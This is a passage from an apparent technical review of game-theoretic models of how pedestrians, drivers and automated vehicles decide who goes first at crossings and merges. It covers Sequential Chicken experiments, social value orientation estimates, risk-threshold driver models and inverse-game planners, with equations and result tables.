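Unlike the regression, the behavioural model can predict how long people hesitate. Over 823 trials in which the pedestrian crossed, the model tended to take more steps to settle when people took longer to set off, but the correlation was weak, at 0.21. The model did particularly badly on people who set off within 1 to 2 seconds, as most did. In one of these trials, a pedestrian at an unmarked crossing set off after 1.2 seconds with the car about 4 seconds away, while the model took unusually many steps to settle and then predicted a wait. Kalantari and colleagues suggest that personality or gender, which their model leaves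 out, may matter in such cases.

### From the simulator to the street

The researchers fitted separate payoffs to each pair and then measured the error on the same trials. That error shows how well a model can describe the behaviour it was fitted to, but a robot needs payoffs that still work with new people.

Kalantari tested that on two zebra crossings in Leeds, where cameras recorded road users at each crossing for a week. After exclusions such as groups of three or more and pedestrians who never turned towards the crossing, 562 encounters between one car and one pedestrian or couple remained. This time, each model had a single set of payoffs for everybody, and the gap between most of the models almost vanished. The error on individual encounters was 0.305 for the revised payoffs with the behavioural method, 0.310 for the baseline with its mixed equilibrium and 0.314 for a regression. The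 revised payoffs with the mixed equilibrium did worse, at 0.356. At one of the two crossings, where a refuge divides the road into separate stages, the baseline had the best BIC of all five models.

The street data covered only marked crossings, so this result seems to offer only limited support for the Nash equilibrium. Pedestrians always had priority, so the data did not test the baseline on changes in priority, which its payoffs cannot represent. Fitting one set of payoffs to everyone also removed the differences between individuals, and Kalantari suggests this as one reason the models' results were so close.

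When Kalantari used the payoffs fitted to the 32 simulator pairs to predict the Leeds encounters, no model predicted the outcomes well. Part of the reason may be that the payoffs reflected conditions specific to the experiment. The simulator pairs were told to act as if they were late, and their choices depended on how long they had waited, while people in the street rarely waited more than 5 seconds. People in both places still went first more often when the gap was longer, so a model could predict the direction of this effect correctly and still get the numbers wrong.

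### A game for every step

The games above treat a crossing as one decision, but a walker and a car have several seconds to watch each other and slow down or keep going. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposes a model called Sequential Chicken, with a separate game at each step.

The model divides both paths into boxes and time into turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle choose at the same moment whether to move one box (slow) or two (fast). They can't steer, stop or signal. If both end up in the last two boxes before the meeting point, each pays the crash cost $C$. Otherwise each pays only for the time taken to get through. Let $y$ and $x$ be the number of boxes that the vehicle and the pedestrian still have to go. The value of a position to the two players is the value of a small game whose four outcomes are the next positions:

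$$v_{y,x}=\text{value}\begin{bmatrix}v_{y-1,\,x-1}&v_{y-1,\,x-2}\\ v_{y-2,\,x-1}&v_{y-2,\,x-2}\end{bmatrix}$$

The value of a position depends on the values of the positions closer to the meeting point, so a computer starts at the meeting point, where the outcomes are known, and works backwards one position at a time. At each position it finds a Nash equilibrium of the two-by-two game and uses the resulting value to solve the next position back. Soni and Fox assume that the two sides have the same costs, which guarantees exactly one mixed equilibrium at each position, and they use that equilibrium.

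A simplified version is short enough to solve by hand. Suppose that both sides are $n$ boxes away, that each slow move costs half a second, and that once one side slows alone the other goes first. Let $w_n$ be the average loss, in seconds, that each side still faces. If both go fast, they are two boxes closer and face $w_{n-2}$. If both slow down, each has lost half a second and faces $w_{n-1}$. The probability of slowing down that leaves the other side indifferent is then

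$$p_n=\frac{w_{n-2}-0.5}{w_{n-2}+w_{n-1}},\qquad w_n=w_{n-2}\,(1-p_n)$$

with $w_1=w_2=C$. With boxes of 20 centimetres, as in Soni and Fox's experiment, this gives the following chances that the pedestrian slows on any one turn.

| Distance from the meeting point | $C=3$ seconds | $C=100$ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 0.5% | 7% |
| 3 metres | 3% | 28% |
| 2 metres | 14% | 55% |
| 1 metre | 39% | 59% |

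Far from the crossing, a crash is unlikely and slowing wastes time. The chance of yielding rises as the pedestrian and vehicle get closer. Suppose a pedestrian starts 4 metres out and the vehicle never gives way. With a crash cost of 100 seconds, the pedestrian has yielded in 90 per cent of encounters by the 2-metre mark, compared with 26 per cent when the crash cost is 3 seconds. By the last turn before the crash boxes, these shares are over 99 per cent and 83 per cent. The cumulative chance of yielding follows an S-shaped curve, and a larger crash cost mostly moves the curve further from the crossing.

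Unlike in the doorway game, an observer can also learn about the crash cost from the moment at which somebody gives way.

### Board games, chocolate and headsets

The model was developed because pedestrians take advantage of vehicles that always stop. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes an automated minibus that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that it would stop for any obstacle, they regularly pushed in front of it, sometimes just for fun, much as Millard-Ball had expected. A vehicle that follows Sequential Chicken always keeps some chance of not yielding, and this threat is meant to make people give way.

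Camara, Romano and colleagues first tested the model with a board game. Sixteen people in eight pairs moved pieces towards a crossing ten squares away by secretly choosing cards marked 1 or 2. In one version, they imagined commuting to the office. In the other, the winner got two chocolates and the loser one, but neither got any if they collided. The researchers looked for the penalties for crashing and for losing time that best explained the moves. Because people often made moves that were almost impossible under the model, the researchers assumed that one move in ten was random. Players cared more about saving time than about avoiding a crash, and they crashed more often when playing for chocolate.

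A piece of cardboard can't hurt anyone, so the result is weak evidence about real collisions. Later, *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction* (Camara, Cosar and Bellotto, 2018) set out a method for tracking people as they walk in a laboratory. According to *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), such laboratory evaluations fitted a single parameter to people researchers had asked to play Sequential Chicken.

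Later experiments used virtual reality, where a car can hit people without harming them. Merat, Camara and colleagues (2019), in *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, had participants cross in front of a virtual car that ran the model, and found that they valued avoiding a collision about eight times as much as saving 0.02 seconds. Taken literally, this means they would risk a certain collision to save more than about 0.16 seconds, which is implausible. They did, however, put avoiding a collision ahead of saving time, unlike the players in the earlier laboratory experiments. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, also used virtual reality, because the model had previously been used only in unrealistic laboratory settings. In related experiments by Camara, Dickinson and colleagues (2020), most participants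 did not expect the car to stop.

### Twenty-seven people and a real vehicle

Soni and Fox replaced the virtual car with a small automated vehicle that carries one passenger. Because an experiment cannot legally run participants over, they slowed both the vehicle and the participants. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Participants had to put a foot in every half-metre tile, which made them about three and a half times slower than usual. An experimenter rode in the vehicle and held down a handle that cut the motors when released. The written instructions told participants that the vehicle would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to pass first. They also said that the passenger would abort any crossing that became dangerous, and that the participant would then count as "dead".

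Every half second, the vehicle estimated whether it and the pedestrian would collide at their current speeds. If so, it played Sequential Chicken, treating a crash as being as bad as a 100-second delay, a value Soni and Fox had taken from the earlier studies. It chose between full speed and half speed at random, using the equilibrium probabilities. Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were conflict states, in which the vehicle and pedestrian were on course to collide.

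The pedestrian eventually went first in 57 per cent of these conflict states and the vehicle in 43 per cent. The procedure was likely to produce a fairly even split, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the meeting point after each crossing that the pedestrian won, and further away after each loss. This was a sensible way to collect many close encounters, but the 57 per cent can't show how often pedestrians would go before such a vehicle on a street.

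The pattern of yielding is better evidence. Soni and Fox dropped the first 2 metres of each walk, where people were still getting up to speed, and calculated the chance of yielding at each distance from the meeting point. The share of pedestrians who had yielded rose along an S-shaped curve, from almost none at 4 metres to nearly all at the end. They then tried different crash costs in the model, and 3 seconds reproduced the curve closely.

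The model fit poorly in the last metre, where it predicted about a one-half chance of yielding but nearly everyone yielded. Soni and Fox suggest that people may freeze in surprise at the closeness, that they may depart from the equilibrium, or that the boxes are too coarse. The model also has no move slower than one box per turn, so it cannot represent somebody who stops. Soni and Fox add that few people got that close without having yielded earlier. For a vehicle, this error is mostly on the safe side, because people give way more often than the model predicts.

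The exceptions were three dangerous cases in which the passenger had to release the handle to stop the vehicle. All three participants said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the handle.

### Three seconds, a hundred or several million

Soni and Fox programmed the vehicle with a crash cost of 100 seconds and inferred a cost of 3 seconds from the pedestrians' behaviour. They would expect people to put a real collision at millions of seconds, and they offer several reasons why the inferred figure is so low. A bump at these speeds would hardly hurt, and participants knew that a person in the vehicle would step in. The model also applies the crash cost whenever both sides are in the boxes at the meeting point, so it counts near misses, which cause only brief discomfort. Many small penalties for closeness could produce the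 same behaviour as one rare and enormous penalty for a crash.

The three people who tested the passenger support the second explanation. They knew that the worst that could happen was the end of a trial. Their objective in the experiment was real, but a vehicle that learned it there and used it in traffic would expect people to hold their course for much too long.

The model gives another reason for caution. Soni and Fox note that when one side is stronger, the mixed equilibrium makes that side yield less but doesn't change how much the pedestrian yields. So if these pedestrians were playing the equilibrium, their yielding should reflect what the vehicle stood to lose, which was 100 seconds. The 3 would then describe what the pedestrians thought the vehicle's stakes were. It measures the pedestrians' own fear only because Soni and Fox assumed that both sides had the same costs.

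The participants also didn't behave like people whose real cost was 3 seconds. A vehicle that plays the model with a cost of 100 yields often enough to make a pedestrian with the same cost indifferent between yielding and not yielding. In the simplified version, a pedestrian with a cost of only 3 would do better never to yield to that vehicle, but participants slowed at once in 26 per cent of the conflict states. They probably didn't know how readily the vehicle would give way, and 20 slow crossings may not have been enough to find out. Soni and Fox acknowledge that in practice both sides are uncertain about each other's costs, and suggest adding that uncertainty to the model.

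Although the vehicle's crash cost was about 33 times the fitted one, the model predicts with either value that a pedestrian who faces a vehicle that keeps coming will very probably yield in the end. With the larger value, it predicts this far too early. In the simplified calculation, a crash cost of 100 gives a prediction that 90 per cent of pedestrians have already given way at 2 metres, when only about a quarter have. A vehicle that held its speed because of that prediction would do so while about three quarters of pedestrians were still walking.

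### How both verdicts can hold

Soni and Fox tested whether the model's curve had the right shape, and they could move the curve by changing one number. Many other models produce a curve of that shape. For example, people might slow down when an approaching vehicle gets uncomfortably close. If that distance varies from person to person around a typical value, the share of people who have yielded will also rise along an S-shaped curve, even though nobody reasons about the vehicle's costs or plays an equilibrium. Soni and Fox did not compare their model with one like this, but they have published the data so that others can.

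Kalantari and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they varied the gap and the priority, kept each pair's payoffs the same across all ten combinations, and checked whether the predicted choices changed as people's choices did. A free parameter can shift a prediction up or down, but in the revised game no permitted value could make the mixed equilibrium respond to priority in the right direction. Sequential Chicken has not been tested this way, because every participant in the vehicle experiment met the same vehicle, programmed with the same cost, at the same kind of crossing.

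The two conclusions are therefore compatible, since people at a crossing can yield more and more as a vehicle approaches, as one equilibrium predicts, and still respond to a change of priority in a way that another equilibrium rules out. The decisive experiment would change only the vehicle's losses from a collision and keep the pedestrian's situation the same, for instance by telling some participants that any contact would wreck an expensive machine. If people play the mixed equilibrium, they should yield more often to the fragile vehicle. Common sense and the behaviour of row players in matching pennies suggest that they would yield less often.

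## Drivers merging into one lane

Drivers on a motorway often slow down to let a merging car in, although they lose time. A model in which all drivers care only about their own journeys struggles to predict this. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) still models drivers as playing a Nash equilibrium, but adds one parameter to each driver's objective. This parameter, social value orientation, comes from psychology and describes how much a person cares about somebody else's rewards compared with their own.

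### One angle from competitive to altruistic

The parameter is an angle, $\varphi$. If $r_1$ is a driver's own reward and $r_2$ is the other driver's, the first driver tries to make this quantity as large as possible over the planning period:

$$g_1=\cos(\varphi_1)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi_1)\,r_2$$

A driver at 0° is selfish, one at 45° gives both rewards equal weight, and one at 90° cares only about the other driver's reward. Negative angles describe competitive drivers, who will accept a loss if the other driver loses more.

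Suppose the driver in the lane loses 2 seconds by opening a gap and the merging driver saves 5. The driver in the lane opens it if $5\sin\varphi>2\cos\varphi$, which holds for any angle above about 22°. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she is mildly considerate or extremely generous, but her exact path reveals more.

Schwarting and colleagues estimated the angles from NGSIM, recordings of traffic on US Highway 101, after learning the drivers' rewards from the same source. For each of 92 merges, they solved the game with a range of candidate angles, compared the predicted paths with the real ones and favoured the angles that came closest. The table gives the squared error in predicted position, relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

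| Model | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline without a game | 1.0 |
| Game with selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle that changes during the merge | 0.753 |

The article's main result is the 25 per cent reduction in the last row. Because the errors are squared, the typical distance between predicted and real positions fell by only about 13 per cent. Modelling the drivers as selfish players in a game accounted for only 5 of the 25 points, and adding the angle accounted for the rest, so the data support the new objective much more strongly than the equilibrium. The score measures positions, so it doesn't show how often the model correctly predicted who would go first.

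Schwarting and colleagues then tested the method in a simulated automated vehicle. In the merging scenario, the other driver's true angle was 80°. The vehicle's estimate was poor while the two cars hardly affected each other, settled close to 80° as they competed for the same space, and drifted away again afterwards. In the other scenario, a left turn across oncoming traffic, the vehicle waited while two selfish drivers went past and turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed down. The researchers assigned the simulated drivers their angles, so these tests show that the method can recover and use such a parameter, but not that people have one.

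### Who goes first from a controlled start

Recorded traffic makes it hard to separate a driver's character from her starting position. A driver who is half a car's length ahead may look pushy only because of that lead. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, controlled the starting positions in an experiment with nine pairs of people. Each person watched a top-down view on a screen of two cars approaching a point where their roads joined. The drivers controlled their speed with pedals and did not have to steer. Neither had priority, and they could not see or hear each other. The researchers told them to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, which carried a penalty of 20 seconds.

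Each trial began in a tunnel, where the drivers could see both cars but not yet control them. The researchers varied the difference in speed, which was either zero or 0.8 metres per second, and the projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed. The headway was never more than 4 metres and the cars were 4.5 metres long, so they would always collide if neither driver did anything. Each pair drove 11 combinations of speed difference and headway ten times each. Across all pairs, 28 of the 990 merges ended in a collision.

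When neither car had an advantage, each side went first about half the time. In five of the other ten combinations, the same side went first in every merge that avoided a collision, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth, there was one exception. In the study's regression, each extra metre of projected headway roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first, while being 0.8 metres per second faster reduced those odds about as much as losing 2.4 metres of headway. This makes sense because a faster car that is due at the merge point at the same moment as the other has to start further back, so the slower driver was visibly ahead when both took control.

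Differences between people therefore mattered mainly when the starting positions were nearly even. Siebinga and colleagues warn against explaining merges in recorded traffic by driving style, because position and speed may be the cause. Their warning also applies to the angles. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged with. But a driver whose lane is about to end is also in a different situation, which the learned rewards may not fully capture.

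None of this is evidence against an equilibrium in who goes first. In most merges without a collision, the driver who ended up in front accelerated at the start and the other braked. Each was best responding to the other, as in the doorway game, and the starting positions seem to have determined the equilibrium before either driver touched a pedal. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that the result agrees with a game-theoretic model from 1999 that treats merging as a single decision. Their participants also merged 110 times with the same partner, and may have learned what that partner would do.

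### How the drivers used the pedals

The evidence against game models lies in how people carried out the choice. Many models assume that a driver keeps optimising, adjusting the pedals at every moment to the best plan. Suppose a driver has $T=5$ seconds to fall $\Delta=5$ metres further back than she otherwise would, and her objective penalises the square of her braking. Her best braking at time $t$ is

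$$a(t)=\frac{3\Delta\,(T-t)}{T^3}$$

She brakes hardest at the start, at 0.6 metres per second squared, and eases off steadily to nothing. If she braked at a constant 0.4 instead, she would fall back by the same 5 metres, but her cost would be one third higher.

Drivers picked a pedal position, held it, and then changed abruptly to another, so many of the speed graphs consist of triangles. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers decide at a few key moments and stick to a plan until it no longer seems good enough. The published version, *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2024), also concludes that drivers do not continuously optimise.

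The graphs rule out the usual smooth objectives, but not every kind of optimising. If moving a foot takes some small effort or attention, an optimising driver may do best by holding the pedal still for a while. In the example, the penalty for a constant brake is a third higher than for the smooth plan, but at such gentle braking she would hardly feel the difference. The same triangles could come from a person who doesn't optimise or from one whose objective has a term that the modeller left out.

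### A model of drivers who replan only when they have to

The Delft researchers had already set out their objections to game-theoretic driver models in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023). Such models assume that drivers rationally maximise a payoff, which experiments contradict. They leave out communication, although drivers signal their intentions through their movements. Most also allow only a few discrete actions, such as merging or yielding, so they can't describe how a driver speeds up or brakes.

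The alternative model works like Siebinga's model of the sidewalk salsa, in which people change their plans only when the risk exceeds a personal limit. Each driver's belief about where the other car will be at each future moment is a bell curve, which the driver updates by watching that car. The risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap at the moment when overlap is most likely. Once the conflict is over and the risk falls below a second, lower limit, the driver returns to normal speed.

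*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) fits the limits to the nine pairs of drivers. In the third pair, the left driver's upper limit was 0.488 and the right driver's was 0.631. If each driver expects the other car's centre to be 4 metres away at the merge point, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the probability that the centres will be within a car's length of each other is about 0.56. This is above the left driver's limit but below the right driver's, so the left driver replans and the right driver carries on, ignoring the model's adjustment for traffic customs. In the experiment, too, the left driver of this pair did most of the collision avoidance.

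Over 990 simulated merges, the model produced 29 collisions, compared with 28 for the human drivers, and left an average gap of 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5. It also reproduced the triangular speed graphs, but simulated drivers sometimes came to a complete stop, which no human driver did. The researchers fitted the limits to the same human merges and chose ten other parameters by hand, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction for new drivers would be. It also does not show how well an equilibrium model with as many adjustable parameters would have done.

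Even without an equilibrium, the model can be wrong about who goes first if one of its parameters is slightly off. In a simulation with an early version, two cars started level and the driver with higher risk limits went first. When the researchers raised the other driver's lower limit from 0.2 to 0.3, that driver went first instead.

### How defenders of game models can answer

Schwarting and colleagues wrote before the Delft experiments, but their article contains a partial answer. They assume only that calculating an equilibrium captures how a driver decides, not that she explicitly calculates one. On this view, a game model should be judged by its predictions, and triangular pedal use matters only if it makes those predictions worse. The triangles would matter to a car that reads intentions from small changes of speed, but not to one that only needs to know who will go first.

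Their model also partly avoids two of the objections. A driver at 45° maximises the joint reward, whereas Siebinga and colleagues describe game models as treating traffic as a competition. The vehicle learns from the other driver's movements, because it keeps re-estimating her angle. Siebinga and colleagues accept that some methods estimate payoffs in this way, but object that these methods estimate only part of the payoff, take the rest as given, and do not treat movement as deliberate communication.

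There is also evidence that drivers consider how their driving affects others. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines a learned driver model that includes how much a driver slows others down, and reports that the model reproduced real driving less accurately without its interaction terms.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested a payoff-maximising driver model in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They rebuilt the model from an existing controller for automated vehicles. Its simulated driver maximises a weighted sum of rewards for speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding other cars. They fitted separate weights to each of 3,279 lane changes on German motorways, then put each simulated driver in the situation its weights came from,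 with perfect knowledge of where the other cars would go. Only 40 per cent changed lanes as the real driver had, while 27 per cent collided with another car, 18 per cent stayed in lane and 15 per cent left the road.

Defenders could object that these simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, the time a car at motorway speed takes to cover about 6 metres. A person who planned no further ahead would crash too, whatever her objective. The test also fixed the other cars' movements in advance, so no driver had to solve a game. The test shows that learning weights from real driving doesn't guarantee realistic driving, and that a designer should check the manoeuvre as well as the distance from the real path. It leaves open whether an equilibrium with a longer horizon would fail in the same way.

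The two sides partly agree. When a driver in the Delft model replans, she optimises comfort and speed within her risk limit. Siebinga and colleagues also consider game theory very suitable for controlling an automated vehicle, but they object to using the vehicle's calculation to predict what people will do.

### Taking turns

Two drivers who meet repeatedly can reciprocate, which no model of a single merge includes. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, recruited 150 pairs of people online to drive small robotic cars remotely. Each pair played ten rounds together, starting at opposite ends of a single road and driving towards each other. Leaving the road to give way cut a car's speed by 75 per cent. Each player's bonus started at $1.50 a round and shrank every second, and a player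 whose car crashed got nothing.

Some cars had no driving assistance. Others had automatic braking, automatic steering that swerved at the last moment, or both. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which players took turns giving way.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
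|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Taking turns looks irrational if a modeller examines each round alone. Suppose the yellow car gives way in round one and the blue car in round two. The payoffs are the same in both rounds, so nothing in the second round explains the swap. If the blue driver expected the yellow car to give way again, his best response was to drive straight on. A modeller who considers only single rounds has to treat his giving way as a mistake or a sudden change in his preferences.

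The earlier example of the gap shows what the single round leaves out. Imagine two neighbours who meet at the same junction every morning and alternate between the main road and the side road. Whoever is on the main road can lose 2 seconds to save the other 5. In a single meeting, a selfish driver never does this. But if a refusal would end the exchange for good, and $\delta$ is the chance that they will meet again, giving way is worth it when

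$$5\delta>2$$

A chance above 40 per cent of meeting again is enough for a selfish driver to give way, so she would give way to her neighbour but not to a stranger. A model that fitted each meeting separately would put her social value orientation angle above 22° with the neighbour and below 22° with the stranger. She plays an equilibrium in both cases, but her game with the neighbour includes future meetings that the model leaves out.

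Automatic steering changed the game by making both cars swerve when both drivers went straight, which cost each driver no more than swerving by hand. Driving straight was therefore at least as good as giving way, whatever the other driver did. One player gave way to the other in 35 per cent of rounds with no assistance or messages, but in only 5 per cent with automatic steering. Players with automatic steering also earned more, about 12 cents a round on average.

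Payoffs do not fully explain how players behaved, though. With both kinds of assistance, an automatic swerve lowered payoffs more than a manual one, so taking turns again gave the highest payoffs. Yet players who could send messages took turns only about a fifth as often as those without assistance. In a further experiment, Shirado and colleagues switched automatic steering off after five rounds, and players did not give way significantly more often afterwards. That comparison included only 15 pairs, so it could have missed a modest recovery. Shirado and colleagues suggest that the assistance stopped people from seeing the road as a shared problem.

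### A motive or a correction

Shirado and colleagues also calculated a social angle for each player in each round. Without assistance, 14 per cent of the angles were within 2.5° of pure self-interest, compared with 79 per cent with automatic steering. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so the difference can't simply be due to one group having more selfish people. They conclude that the assistance changed people's social value orientation.

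A simpler explanation is that automatic steering changed what selfish people had to do. The angle compares how far a player's own car travelled with how much road the player gave up to the other car. Without assistance, a selfish player who expects the other car to keep coming has to swerve, because a crash earns nothing, and the swerve counts as generosity. With automatic steering, the same player can drive straight on, and the angle falls to about zero even though the motive is the same.

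Schwarting and colleagues avoid this error by solving the game. In their model, a driver at 0° can brake to save herself from a crash. But if the rewards leave out a driver's reason for braking, her braking can still look like generosity. If she eases off because her exit is coming up, she loses no time by opening a gap, and a model that assumes she loses 2 seconds will infer an angle above 22°.

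The model fit the highway data best when the angle could change during a merge. In one example, the driver in the lane looked selfish after two seconds, more generous after five, when she dropped back, and selfish again once the other car was in front of her and she closed the gap. She may have briefly wanted to be kind, but her estimated angle would rise and fall in the same way if she had noticed the other car late or waited to see whether it would brake. An angle that can change every moment can compensate for many such modelling errors, and the improvement from 0.821 to 0.753 doesn't show which ones it compensated for.

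Some of what the angle measures is probably a real motive. In Shirado's experiment, players were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, whatever they had earned, so people care about more than their own time. The constant angle also gave a squared error 13 per cent lower than the selfish game did, but the researchers chose the best angle separately for each merge, which would improve the fit even if drivers had no stable motive.

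If the angle measures a motive, it should carry over from one situation to another. Researchers could estimate a driver's angle when she starts slightly ahead in the Delft simulator and use it to predict what she does when she starts level, or they could measure it beforehand with psychologists' tests. Until such a test succeeds, it is safest to use the angle only to keep correcting predictions of the next few seconds. An automated vehicle that turns across traffic because it has classified an oncoming driver as altruistic is relying on her to keep slowing down. If she braked for some other reason, she may speed up again halfway through the turn.

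## A robot that estimates a person's goal while moving

A robot that uses an estimated objective only to predict the next few seconds has to keep updating the estimate as it drives. Liu and colleagues built a planner that does this at every step. In their simplest test, a chase, a robot has to stay close to another agent without knowing where that agent is heading. The other agent's cost rises with its squared distance from its goal and with how hard it accelerates. A steep penalty also applies if the two come within a set distance of each other. An agent could accept that penalty in exchange for a shorter path, but a hard limit rules out any plan that brings them that close.

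### One pass through the loop

The planner keeps the other agent's last ten positions, which cover one second. The positions are noisy, so it also estimates where every agent really was at the start of that second.

The robot then solves the game using its goal estimate from the previous pass and compares the resulting path with the observed positions. If they differ, it adjusts the estimate slightly in the direction that reduces the sum of the squared gaps, then repeats. This is gradient descent, a standard way to fit a model to data. Finding the direction is the hard part, because the predicted path is the solution to a game, and changing one agent's goal changes what every agent does.

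Liu and colleagues use equations that hold at an equilibrium. For each agent, they write down the conditions that a plan must meet if no small change is to lower that agent's cost. They stack these conditions into one system, $F(z,\theta)=0$, where $z$ holds everybody's plans and $\theta$ is the unknown goal. If $\theta$ changes slightly, $z$ has to change in a way that keeps $F$ at zero, so

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}$$

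Once the planner has solved the game, this step takes only one further set of linear equations.

A made-up example is small enough to work by hand. A person and a robot move side by side down a wide corridor. She would like to walk $g$ metres to the right of the centre line, the robot would like to stay on the line, and both prefer more space between them. If she walks at $x$ and the robot drives at $y$, their costs are

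$$J_P=(x-g)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2\qquad\qquad J_R=y^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

The equilibrium is $x=1.5g$ and $y=-0.5g$, so each gives the other some room. Suppose the robot sees her walking at 0.6 metres and currently estimates that $g$ is 0.2. The game then predicts 0.3 metres, which is too close to the centre. Every metre added to $g$ moves the prediction by 1.5 metres, and with a step size of 0.2 the update is

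$$g\leftarrow g-0.2\times 2\times 1.5\times(1.5g-0.6)$$

This gives an estimate of her goal of 0.38 after one step and 0.398 after two, close to the true value of 0.4. A method that ignored the robot's effect on her would give 0.6.

When the estimate stops changing, or after 30 corrections, the planner solves the game once more with the new estimate of the goal, this time for the coming second. The robot carries out the first tenth of a second of its own part of the solution, then starts again.

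Hard limits can prevent the robot from learning about a person's goal. If a driver is stuck behind a slower car at the minimum allowed distance, a slightly higher preferred speed would not change her path. The formula then gives a derivative of zero, so the robot's estimate of her preferred speed does not change.

### Seven vehicles and one merge

Liu and colleagues also tested the planner on a simulated car merging from a ramp onto a busy road with up to six other vehicles. The planner is not given the lane or speed that each of the others prefers. For each number of vehicles, the team ran 100 trials with random starting positions, speeds and preferences. The table gives the results for seven vehicles.

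| How the merging car predicts the others | Error in their parameters | Error in their paths | Collisions | Times it found no valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates their objectives, with hard limits | 0.46 | 1.89 m | 1 | 1 |
| Estimates their objectives, without hard limits | 1.93 | 2.01 m | 7 | 22 |
| Assumes they want their starting lane and speed | 2.44 | 8.18 m | 8 | 8 |
| Assumes constant velocity, with no game | none | 3.07 m | 43 | 848 |

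The second row shows the 2021 method by Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, which ignores hard limits when it infers objectives. Liu and colleagues used a soft penalty for closeness in place of those limits during inference, but kept all the limits for planning. The first two rows therefore differ only in the objectives the car attributes to the others.

Without the hard limits, the error in the objectives' parameters was about four times as large, but the average error in the other cars' predicted paths was only 6 per cent larger. Even so, the car collided seven times instead of once.

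Suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second but is stuck behind a car doing 20. A method without hard limits has to explain her speed mainly by her preferences, so it concludes that she wants to drive at not much more than 20. Its prediction is right while she is stuck, but when the car ahead changes lane, she accelerates into the gap that a merging car was about to use.

The mean path error was 12 centimetres larger without the hard limits, but a mean can hide occasional large errors. The difference could be 12 extra centimetres in every prediction, which would hardly matter, or 2.4 extra metres in one prediction out of 20.

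The other rows also show that average path error is a poor guide to safety. The car that assumed constant velocity predicted paths far better than the one that assumed starting preferences, but collided more than five times as often. It treated the others as moving obstacles that would not respond to it, so it often found no way in.

The collision counts, one and seven, are small, and if the two methods were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 6 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues report that the improvement in safety is statistically significant, and the difference in dead ends, 22 against one, also supports an improvement. With three vehicles, neither method had a collision, so the hard limits seem to matter mainly in dense traffic.

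The planner was also too slow in dense traffic. With seven vehicles, it needed 0.68 seconds to compute each 0.1-second step, and it ran in real time only with three or fewer. Liu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to supply a good first guess at the objectives, which cut computing time by more than 60 per cent and made the results only slightly worse.

### A wrong parameter that does no harm yet

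An earlier planner, *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020), estimates objectives without derivatives. It gives each of the other cars three unknown parameters: a preferred speed, a preferred lane and a weight on keeping its distance, which the paper calls aggressiveness. The robot represents its belief about these as a bell curve. At each step it picks a few guesses spread around the centre of the curve, seven for one other car or thirteen for two, and solves the game for each. It then shifts the curve towards the guesses that best predicted where the cars went next. With three cars in total, the planner updated about 40 times a second.

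Over 12 seconds of simulated driving, the typical error fell by a factor of 100 for the preferred speed, 20 for the preferred lane, and only 2 for the distance weight. But after about one second, the robot predicted paths nearly as well as a planner that knew every objective exactly, so a large error in one parameter did not make its predictions much worse.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues explain that the distance weight has no effect while cars are far apart, so the robot can't learn it and doesn't need it. Once the cars get close, the weight affects how they move, and the robot can learn it. This is reassuring when cars approach each other gradually, but in a sudden encounter the robot has to act before it has had time to learn the weight.

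The robot allows for its uncertainty by drawing an ellipse around the paths that its guesses predict and staying outside it. In one scenario, an obstacle blocks the other car's lane, so the driver has to change lanes. At first the ellipse covers both the driver cutting in and the driver yielding, so the robot slows down. It speeds up again when the ellipse shrinks. Such a zone can also block the whole road and leave the robot unable to move.

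The method assumes that the other drivers are what Le Cleac'h and colleagues call "ideal" players, who know everybody's true objectives, including the robot's, and solve the same game. Without this assumption, the robot would have to "estimate the estimates" that other drivers have formed. The planner still did well in simulations where the drivers' knowledge was slightly noisy, but drivers who seriously misjudge each other are a harder case.

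### A pedestrian with two possible goals

A bell curve has a single peak and a gradient method returns a single goal, so neither suits a person who may be going to one of two places. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a jaywalker in the middle of the road. She is probably walking to the right-hand kerb, but she has just looked back and may return to the left one. The car has to pass behind her, so the safe side depends on her goal.

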